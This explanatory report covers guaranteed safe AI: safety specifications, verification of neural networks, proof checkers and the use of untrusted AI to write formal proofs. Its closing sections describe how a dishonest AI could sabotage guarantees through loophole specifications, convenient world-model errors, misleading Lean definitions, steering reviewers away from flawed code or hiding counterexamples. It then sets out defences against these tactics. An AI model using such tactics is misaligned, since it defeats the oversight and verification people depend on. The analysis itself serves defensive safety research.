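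Examples work very well for testing a specification when someone knows the right answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), ordinary test cases and a few that were meant to fail exposed every specification defect in a set of 110 programs. Safety specifications for new technology are harder to test this way because people may not have imagined the dangerous cases.

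AI systems can look for such cases, but failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI system checked 3,002 specifications for disagreements with the requests behind them and found none. Either the specifications were very good or the system missed their flaws. Researchers could plant known errors in the specifications to test whether the system finds them.

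Amster and colleagues improved on a simple AI judge by dividing the work between two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and the other compares the translation with the request. For one formal language, this caught 94.5% of the faulty specifications and wrongly rejected about 8% of the good ones. For another language, it caught fewer faults than a single model with the same guidance (88% compared with 96%), but raised fewer false alarms. The translation is also useful in a fallback because it lets people who can't read formal languages take part in the review. All these methods assume that the AI helpers aren't deliberately hiding a gap.

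### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect definition of harm doesn't settle how high a probability of harm to allow. Suppose 1,000 AI controllers each get approval every day under the limit of one in 10,000. Together they could cause about 36 harmful incidents a year. If the public would tolerate only one a year, each controller would have to meet a daily limit of about 2.7 in a million. No single developer can set this limit, because it depends on how many other systems are running and on who bears the risk.

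Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI includes the condition that the specification should reflect society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They argue that written specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outsiders can challenge them. The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis proposes that groups with different interests deliberate over acceptable risks, and that formal bargaining methods combine their preferences, even when information about them is incomplete.

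Deliberation is the right way to settle questions of value, such as whether a small planned blackout is better than a slight chance of a large one. It won't catch technical mistakes, such as a formula that wrongly accepts an empty list. It is also slow, so people would have to agree on the main limits before a stall. During a stall, developers with an expensive unused model would be pressing for loose limits.

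### Compared with aligning a general agent

Writing a safety specification looks easier than alignment because the specification only has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, not capture everything people want. Alignment can also fail because a system may not adopt its developers' aims, even if they stated them correctly. A gatekeeper needs only a correct specification, an accurate world model and a sound verifier.

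Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should optimise, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This argument is less convincing for language models, which learn concepts such as harm from examples and written principles without anyone defining them. An aligned assistant could use this understanding to fill the gaps in a careless instruction, but a verifier approves whatever the formula permits, so the formula has to cover far more than an instruction to a trustworthy assistant would.

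A level 4 specification would use some of that understanding by having a neural network determine what counts as harm. People would then have to check the network. It could be simpler than the agent and make no plans of its own, but it would have to classify unfamiliar cases correctly, even if the agent looks for cases that the network would get wrong.

Specifying safety is clearly easier than aligning a powerful AI when the task has a few well-known dangers, but writing a comprehensive specification for a general agent may be as hard as aligning it. Developers could instead rule out only a short list of catastrophes, which people would find easier to agree on. Much of the difficulty would then lie in building the world model. For example, "no more than a thousand deaths" is a short specification, but to check it for a general agent, a verifier would need a model of everything the agent might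 cause.

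## Proving properties of systems that contain neural networks

Given a world model and a specification, a verifier still has to show that the AI system meets the specification. Neural networks make this hard because nobody designed the calculations they perform. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model can have trillions of them.

### Where testing ends and a sound bound begins

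Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they give. Level 0 gives no quantitative assurance, and levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Testers might improvise (level 1), use a standard set of tests to compare systems (level 2), or fill in test templates at random (level 3). At level 4, a program chooses each new test based on what the system did in the last one. At level 5, the program also looks at the system's internal states.

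The methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and level 7 starts where trouble seems most likely. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when the testing stops. Suppose a grid controller can face a million different situations, and a tester has tried 990,000 of them without a failure. She knows that at most 1% of the situations are dangerous, but the chance of a failure could still be higher than 1%, because the untested situations may be the ones that arise in every heatwave.

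Verifiers at level 9 and above give a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is never higher than the verifier's figure. A proof that failure is impossible is a level 9 result with a bound of zero. Level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and understand, but formal proofs don't need this because a proof checker can check them.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong guarantees. Level 8 looks too weak for a fallback, because an untrusted system might misbehave only in situations that nobody covered.

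### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, which outputs a network could produce from a whole set of inputs, whereas testing runs one input at a time.

Suppose a tiny network decides how far to adjust a power station's output. Its input x is the deviation of the grid's frequency from normal, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has two neurons,

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

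and its output is y = a + b. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method tracks the range of each number separately. Since a and b each range from 0 to 1, the method gives an upper bound of 2 for y, and the proof fails. In fact y never exceeds 1, because a and b are never both positive, but the separate ranges don't show this.

A better method replaces each neuron with a straight line that is never below it:

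a ≤ (1 + x)/2

b ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the engineers add the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

If the lines are too loose, a verifier can split the inputs into smaller sets. For x between 0 and 1, b is always 0, so even the simple ranges give y ≤ 1. The other half gives the same bound. But each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them early. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers usually handle large networks with incomplete methods, which never give a false proof but sometimes give no answer.

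### Barrier and supermartingale certificates

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. The small grid model had three states, so engineers could calculate the risk hour by hour. They can't do this when the state is a temperature or a position, which can take infinitely many values. Instead, they look for a function V that gives every state a danger score.

Engineers can prove that a deterministic system is safe by finding a barrier certificate, a function that gives each state a score. The score must start below some threshold, never rise from one step to the next, and be at or above the threshold in every unsafe state. The system can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

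If chance does play a part, the score may sometimes rise, as long as it doesn't rise on average. The conditions are:

- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s;
- the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(s);
- V(s) ≥ L for every unsafe state, where L is some positive number.

Mathematicians call a process that meets the first two conditions a nonnegative supermartingale. With all three conditions,

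P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ V(start) / L

To see why, suppose we follow the system until it first reaches an unsafe state and stop there. The average final score can't be higher than V(start). If the system reaches an unsafe state with probability p, those cases contribute at least p × L to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So p × L is at most V(start).

For example, suppose a power line is 3 degrees above its normal temperature and fails at 10 degrees above. A controller reduces the current until the line is back to normal. Each minute, the temperature rises by one degree with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise falls by one degree. If d is the number of degrees above normal, let V be 4ᵈ. The expected score after the next minute is

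0.2 × 4ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.8 × 4ᵈ⁻¹ = 0.8 × 4ᵈ + 0.2 × 4ᵈ = 4ᵈ

so the score doesn't rise on average. The chance that the line fails before it cools is therefore at most 4³/4¹⁰, or one in 16,384. The exact figure is one in 16,644, so the bound is very tight.

The same certificate handles Knightian uncertainty. If the chance of a rise is below 0.2, the expected score falls, so the bound holds for any value from 0 to 0.2, even if the value changes every minute. If the chance could be as high as 0.25, the engineers would need a different function, such as 3ᵈ, which weakens the bound to one in 2,187.

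Nobody can guess a suitable function for a realistic system, so researchers train a second neural network to act as V and then prove that it meets the conditions in every state. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) does this for systems that change continuously, including some with neural controllers, and uses bound propagation for the proof. The training uses only samples of the system's behaviour, but a badly trained certificate fails the check. Researchers can also train the controller and its certificate together, so that the controller learns behaviour that is easy to certify.

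### The largest networks in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition is a good guide to what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In the main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

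The table lists some of the networks in the 2026 competition. The times are average limits per problem, so a tool may finish much sooner.

| Network | Parameters | What a tool has to prove | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold for every state, in two to six dimensions | About 1.5 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives acceptable turning advice for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | About 2 minutes |
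| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan stays close enough to the grid's physical limits when demand varies slightly | 10 minutes |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 20 minutes |

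The winner's 94% success rate is weak evidence of how well verification works on large networks. Nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, and just 18 concern VGG16. Most of the image problems are also local, meaning they test only whether small changes to one particular photograph could change its label. They don't cover whether the label is right or what happens with other photographs.

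Verifiers' performance falls quickly as networks grow. When one of the competition's organisers tested an image network with α,β-CROWN, 6.6% of the problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds, compared with 14.3% for a wider version of the same network. The vision transformer problems use models cut down to two or three layers to keep verification manageable, and these models label only about 60% of images correctly.

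Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer for the winner, but 94 for the tool in fourth place. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool claims to have proved. A fallback would need such proofs from the start, particularly if AI systems write the verifiers. Claude has already written one, Vibecheck, in two months under human direction. It came second, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers for it.

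These networks are far smaller than frontier language models. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG16 and more than ten million times as large as the competition's vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The paper certifies how individual attention layers, which determine how much weight earlier words get when the model processes each word, respond to small changes in their input. Its main test covered five text samples.

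The number of possible inputs also makes neural networks hard to verify, in addition to their size. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ inputs of 20 tokens. A verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try all of them unless it is given a set of inputs with structure it can exploit, such as all the sentences that fit a given grammar.

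Developers could instead limit how strongly any change in a model's input can affect its output. But the limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 100 layers can at most double a change, the whole model could still magnify it by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Much stricter limits would prevent the model from focusing sharply on the relevant words, which it must do to follow an exact procedure.

Nobody can currently prove a useful safety property of a frontier language model for all the text it might receive. Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to define harmful text as a formula.

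### Proving the parts separately

Verifiers can handle larger systems if engineers prove each part safe on its own and then combine the results. In this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a guarantee that holds as long as a stated assumption about its surroundings is true.

Suppose two neighbouring power grids, North and South, trade electricity. Engineers have proved the following:

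- If North is stable and South draws at most 100 megawatts from it this hour, North will be stable next hour. While stable, North draws at most 80 megawatts from South.
- If South is stable and North draws at most 90 megawatts from it this hour, South will be stable next hour. While stable, South draws at most 95 megawatts from North.

Each guarantee satisfies the other grid's assumption, since 95 is below 100 and 80 is below 90. If both grids are stable now, both will be stable in an hour, and the same reasoning applies to every hour after that. The argument is valid, though it looks circular, because what each grid does this hour supports a conclusion about the next. If South might draw 120 megawatts in a heatwave, its engineers couldn't prove the limit of 95, and they would discover on paper that the two grids can't rely on each other.

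The savings can be enormous. Ten parts with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combined states, whereas separate proofs deal with only 10,000.

Capucci and Myers (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. The parts can be simple machines, systems with random behaviour, or physical systems described by differential equations. To join them, engineers must show that each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees and the engineers' own assumptions about the outside world. A second rule transfers a proof about a simplified model to any detailed system that the model soundly represents, as with the car and its 10-metre sections. Capucci and Myers also extend the method to Lyapunov functions, which are similar to danger scores but show that a system settles after a disturbance. The work is purely theoretical,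 and they leave practical tools to later research. The British agency behind Safeguarded AI helped fund it.

Engineers can use the same idea to isolate a neural network from the rest of a system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts with a safety property of the whole system and derives a narrower condition for the network. For a car, the condition might be that the network steers back towards the middle of the lane whenever the car nears the edge. A specialised verifier proves that the network meets this condition. Engineers then use ordinary mathematical software to prove, without considering the network's parameters, that any network meeting the condition keeps the car on the road.

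Engineers can also combine probabilistic guarantees. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) divides a long task into stages and trains a separate neural controller for each, with its own supermartingale certificate. The probabilities multiply across stages, so a 99% guarantee per stage gives only a 37% guarantee over 100 stages.

Some parts of a system have no obvious guarantee to prove, such as the network that recognises pedestrians in a car's camera images. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest automatically inferring what each part must do from the safety requirement for the whole car. Someone still has to show that the camera network meets its requirement, and for real streets the evidence will mostly come from tests.

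A joined proof also covers only the connections that people have modelled. For instance, two AI controllers might affect each other through the price of gas, even if neither controller's proof includes it.

### Compact proofs

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network computes its answers, and their discoveries may make proofs much shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

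To prove how accurately a model finds the largest of four numbers between 1 and 64, the most direct method is to run it on every input, which takes about 17 million runs. If researchers believe the model works by giving more attention to larger numbers and then copying the largest, they can instead check that it pays more attention to the larger number in each pair and that it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes only a few thousand checks, though the proof must also allow for anything else the network does. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the accuracy it establishes will be low.

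Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better explanations lead to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was that a proof must allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained errors, each of up to 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically no more than about 0.1. A proof has to assume they all have the same sign, which gives a total of 1. In a deep network, these worst-case errors compound.

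Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, but treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Nothing in this line of work is close to a safety proof for a large model.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid the problem of worst cases by producing estimates instead of proofs. Its methods resemble bound propagation but track averages and correlations, rather than extreme values, through the network.

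For the two-neuron network, if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the method gives each neuron an average value of 0.25 and correctly estimates the average of y as 0.5. But if it treats the neurons as independent, it estimates the variance of y as 0.21, when the true variance is 0.08 because one neuron is on only when the other is off. An "explanation", in ARC's sense, would give the algorithm this relationship so that it could correct its estimate.

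The aim is to estimate the probability of catastrophes too rare to appear in tests. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe it. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. ARC expects the explanations for real networks to be as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, but only an algorithm would have to use them.

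The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of an untrained network with random parameters without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better with rare events. Taking n samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities much lower than 1/n, but with similar computation the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower to within 30%.

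Training creates much more complicated relationships between neurons, and the algorithm can't yet handle them. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple maths problems but can't derive that rate from how the model works.

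Christiano nevertheless considers the approach the most promising backup plan if existing alignment methods break down. He estimates a 20–30% chance that they will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

Even if ARC succeeds, its estimates won't be sound bounds. An explanation that misses a hidden trigger could make a dangerous model look safe. ARC also doesn't require explanations to be verifiable, because it plans to build them alongside the model during training. So developers would have to run the explaining algorithm themselves from the start of training, and couldn't safely accept an explanation from an untrusted AI afterwards.

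### Checking outputs instead of the network

The other option, checking each output or plan as in the gatekeeper workflow, avoids most of the difficulties with neural networks. If an AI system plans the next day's hourly power generation for 50 power stations, the plan consists of 1,200 numbers. The verifier checks those numbers against the world model, regardless of the size of the network that produced them.

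Software is another suitable output. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, which prevents many common security flaws. The verifier would have to show that the new program behaves the same as the old one and has no vulnerabilities of specified kinds. The world model can be small, since it only needs to describe the program's inputs and what an attacker could do.

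The disadvantage of verifying a network's outputs instead of the network itself is that every output needs its own check. A day is plenty of time to check a plan for the power grid, but a car that adjusts its steering 20 times a second leaves only 50 milliseconds for each check. Engineers can avoid this delay by asking a powerful AI system to design a small controller and verifying the controller in advance. Current tools can verify a controller with 13,000 parameters, like the collision-avoidance networks. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary programs, which AI systems would either write directly or extract from trained networks.

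A small verified network can give a false sense of security if it depends on a large unverified one, as the text classifiers in the competition do. Their designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen what reaches a larger AI system. But each classifier receives only a list of 30 numbers, which a language model has derived from each input sentence. The proof doesn't show that the language model will give a dangerous sentence the right numbers.

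Checking outputs works only if the outputs are simpler than the system that produced them. In automated alignment research, the most important output is the next AI model, so a verifier would have to check another neural network, probably larger than the one that produced it.

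## Having untrusted AI write the proofs

A fallback would need far more proofs than human experts could write. AI systems, including ones whose aims nobody can confirm, would have to write most of them. This might be safe because a formal proof, though hard to find, is easy to check no matter who wrote it.

### Finding and checking

A person may have to try one divisor after another to find the factors of 8,051. But if a known liar suggests 83 and 97, she can still confirm the answer in a minute by multiplying them.

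The gap can be much larger for formal proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the problem with the company's AI, Claude, for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one proof checker accepted the result after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

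Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that using a computer program to check an AI's proofs is not circular, because AI models are statistical and fuzzy, whereas a proof checker follows fixed rules literally.

### One theorem from statement to accepted proof

Suppose an AI controller sets the output of a generator that overheats above 100 megawatts. Engineers put a small program, the limiter, between the two:

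limit(x) = x if x ≤ 100, and 100 otherwise

They want a proof that limit(x) ≤ 100 for every whole number x. They could get one as follows in Lean, a language for writing both programs and formal proofs:

1. The engineers write the program and the statement.
2. An untrusted AI writes a proof with two cases. If x is at most 100, limit(x) is x, which is at most 100. If x is above 100, limit(x) is exactly 100.
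3. Lean translates this short text into a complete record of the logical steps.
4. Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that acts as the proof checker, checks the record.
5. The engineers list the axioms that the proof used, in case the AI simply added "limit(x) ≤ 100" as a new axiom.

If a typing error had turned the first 100 in the program into 1,000, limit(500) would be 500 and the statement would be false, so no AI could write a correct proof of it. Errors in the translation at step 3 are harmless too, because the kernel checks the result. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes this as deliberate in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* and argues that a proof system can't be sound if it relies on an untrusted part not producing a bad step.

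Even after the kernel has accepted the proof, the engineers have to trust several things.

| What they trust | What could go wrong | How they can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The generator really overheats at 90 megawatts | Read the statement and consult the manufacturer |
| Axioms | Two axioms contradict each other, so that anything follows | Allow only a few standard axioms |
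| Proof checker | A bug lets a false proof through | Run several checkers by different authors |
| Compiler | It mistranslates the checker or the limiter into machine code | Use two compilers, or prove properties of the machine code |
| Hardware | A faulty chip gives the wrong result | Repeat the check on other machines |
| World model | The generator responds late, or someone can bypass the limiter | Test the real equipment |

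Engineers can remove some of these. As Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, if they prove properties of the compiled program, they no longer need to trust the compiler that produced it. They need an accurate formal description of the processor instead.

### Bugs in proof checkers

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually gives 1. The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, which accepted it. Three days later, another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

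A second checker called nanoda, written by a different author in a different language, should have caught the error, but a week-old version missed it because of an unrelated bug. The false proof was arranged so that the expression the kernel failed to inspect was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

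Independent checkers are still worth having, since the false proof needed two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But multiplying the two checkers' error rates would greatly understate the risk from a prover searching for a proof that passes both.

Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under heavy human supervision. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts is consistent, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. The compiler that builds con-leche could still introduce an error, so the developers made a second version in another programming language, Rust, and proved that it follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

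Letting an AI write the checker for AI proofs is less risky than it sounds. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a dishonest author would have had to get a bad proof past an older checker. A fallback should therefore keep some checkers that predate the AI it guards against.

Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But he also reports a spike in 2026 in the number of checker bugs that people found with AI help. His experience is reassuring about current agents, but the fallback is meant for a model that might try to exploit such bugs.

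### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The day after he released it, the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to judge AI-written Lean proofs.

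They first considered whether the formal statement was right. It is a single line of Mathlib that says all points where the zeta function equals zero have real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. Number theorists had already vetted it. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. Next, two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched a file containing only Mathlib's statement. Finally, several checkers in different programming languages accepted the exported proof.

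These tests included precautions against a dishonest author. Compiling a Lean proof can run its author's code, which could in principle interfere with the check. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an export of the proof that can't run as a program. Comparing the theorem with a separate statement file also kept the author from quietly changing the theorem.

The checker is small, but checking a proof of this size takes a powerful computer. The exported file is 62 gigabytes. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine an earlier AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, and his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

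Five days after the Riemann announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. The theorem statements were identical, so nobody had to vet them again. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a five-hour run in which all six of Lean's checkers accepted the short version.

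Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with AI help, but it relies on 13 hypotheses it doesn't prove. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom ENTER.CO quotes, considers the proof exceedingly likely to be correct but says no human understands it. This is encouraging for a fallback, because people now have excellent reasons to believe a result without following the reasoning or trusting whoever produced it.

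### Proofs about software

Guaranteed safe AI needs proofs about programs and machines. The historical baseline for such proofs is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its developers reported in 2009 that they had spent about 20 person-years verifying 8,700 lines of code. Extending the proofs to another kind of processor also took years. In 2024, Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, proved that seL4 behaves correctly on 64-bit Arm chips, but it didn't finish proving that seL4 keeps applications' information confidential on them until August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as building it.

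AI has made this work much faster. In "vericoding", an AI system receives a formal specification and writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. When researchers introduced a benchmark for this in 2025, off-the-shelf models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.4 solved 95% of a 423-task subset of those Lean tasks. Part of the gain came from a better procedure, since the model could search Mathlib and had up to 50 calls per task.

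The benchmark's tasks come with specifications and are much smaller than most useful software. Later in 2026, AI systems verified programs that people use:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with a company called Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. They concern the compiled code.
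- Google DeepMind verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, also in compiled form. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the program's individual instructions. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, although earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation helped, and the proof doesn't cover the whole app.

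AI systems have also helped to prove properties of the software boundary around a model, without anyone having to trust the model.

These gains over seL4 are very large, although the projects proved different properties and are hard to compare directly. They suggest that writing proofs will not be the main bottleneck for a fallback that verifies ordinary programs. This conclusion does not extend to proofs about large neural networks, which still face the difficulties described in the previous section.

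### Why progress in mathematics carries over unevenly

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though nobody has proved it, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it means to run a country's power grid safely, so someone has to write one. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes the same difficulty for ordinary software, whose rules are much messier than those of mathematics.

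Formal statements can be wrong even in mathematics. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all three numbers to be zero. Other statements are hard to check because they are long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. And a valid Lean proof may prove something other than what readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its new theorems, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did.

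Famous results have had similar problems. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the team that found the mismatch, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* makes a more serious complaint about OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists. It argues that the proof establishes a weak kind of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes.

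When a mathematical statement contains a mistake, attempts to prove it often fail. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one of the groups on the list were defined incorrectly, the theorem would probably be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it.

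Leaving a danger out of a safety specification often makes the proof easier, because more systems meet the specification. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the specification is complete. An error in a world model has the same effect if it makes the world look safer than it is.

Even a very capable model is much worse at working out which property should hold than at checking a property it is given. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. In one method, Claude Mythos 5 tried to write an informal proof that the program was correct. It found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because naming the broken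 rule also gives the model a strong hint about where to look.

### How an untrusted AI could sabotage a guarantee

Suppose engineers ask an untrusted AI for a specification that rules out blackouts, and it defines a blackout as a meter reading of zero. A disconnected meter gives no reading, so a controller that disconnects the meters whenever the power fails meets the specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof of this. Honest authors also leave gaps by mistake, but a dishonest author can deliberately put a gap where reviewers are least likely to look.

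The AI could also put a convenient error into the world model. Suppose a city loses power only if two transmission lines fail on the same day, and records show that each line fails on about one day in 1,000. The AI's model treats the failures as independent, which makes the chance of losing both 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. But the lines run through the same valley, and half of each line's failures happen in storms that bring down both. The true chance is about one in 2,000, or 500 times higher. The proof is still valid, and the model's failure rate for each line matches the records.

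Misleading definitions can also get past every proof checker. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two tricks, and rechecking the proof with the kernel exposes another. But three files pass all the automated checks because their definitions are misleading, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice.

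### Defences against sabotage

**Human audit** is the most direct defence, and it works best when there is little to read. At an assumed 50 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about three weeks of full-time work to read the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem, and about 170 years to read Alpöge's original proof. Reviewers should therefore keep the specification and the world model in separate files, as the Lean community did with the Riemann statement, and leave the proof to the checkers.

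Reviewers also have to decide for themselves what to read. In the Signal project, AI agents flagged 1% of the code for people to review. This is a sensible way to save time if the AI is honest, but a dishonest AI would steer reviewers away from the code that most needs checking.

**Independent drafts** make it harder for a single author to hide a gap in a specification. Two teams can each write a specification without seeing the other's, and an AI system can try to prove the two equivalent. If one draft treats a disconnected meter as a blackout and the other doesn't, no proof exists, and people can investigate the difference. The defence is weak if copies of the same model write both drafts, because they may omit the same thing even without communicating. At least one draft should come from people or a model they have better reasons to trust.

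It also helps to restrict what whoever writes a specification knows. *Containment Verification* describes an AI pipeline with an information barrier that prevents it from producing a specification that is true by definition. Further checks reject specifications that are vacuous or fail to discriminate. These measures were designed to catch poor work, and an AI that deliberately left a subtle gap might still get past them.

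**Searching for counterexamples** suits an untrusted AI well. If it finds a controller that meets the specification and still leaves the city without power, people can check the case without trusting the AI. They learn much less when it reports finding nothing, because it may have missed a counterexample or hidden one. In Anthropic's experiment, the best model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was presumably trying, yet it found 15 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed code without any hint of the broken rules. Some of these bugs may have been in its training data. It found five of the nine that no model recognised in a separate memory test.

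Cases that are meant to fail can test a specification for real software too. Google DeepMind applied its method to old versions of Signal with flaws that developers had since fixed, and the proofs correctly failed. The specification was therefore strong enough to exclude those flaws, but this is little evidence that it excludes kinds nobody has discovered.

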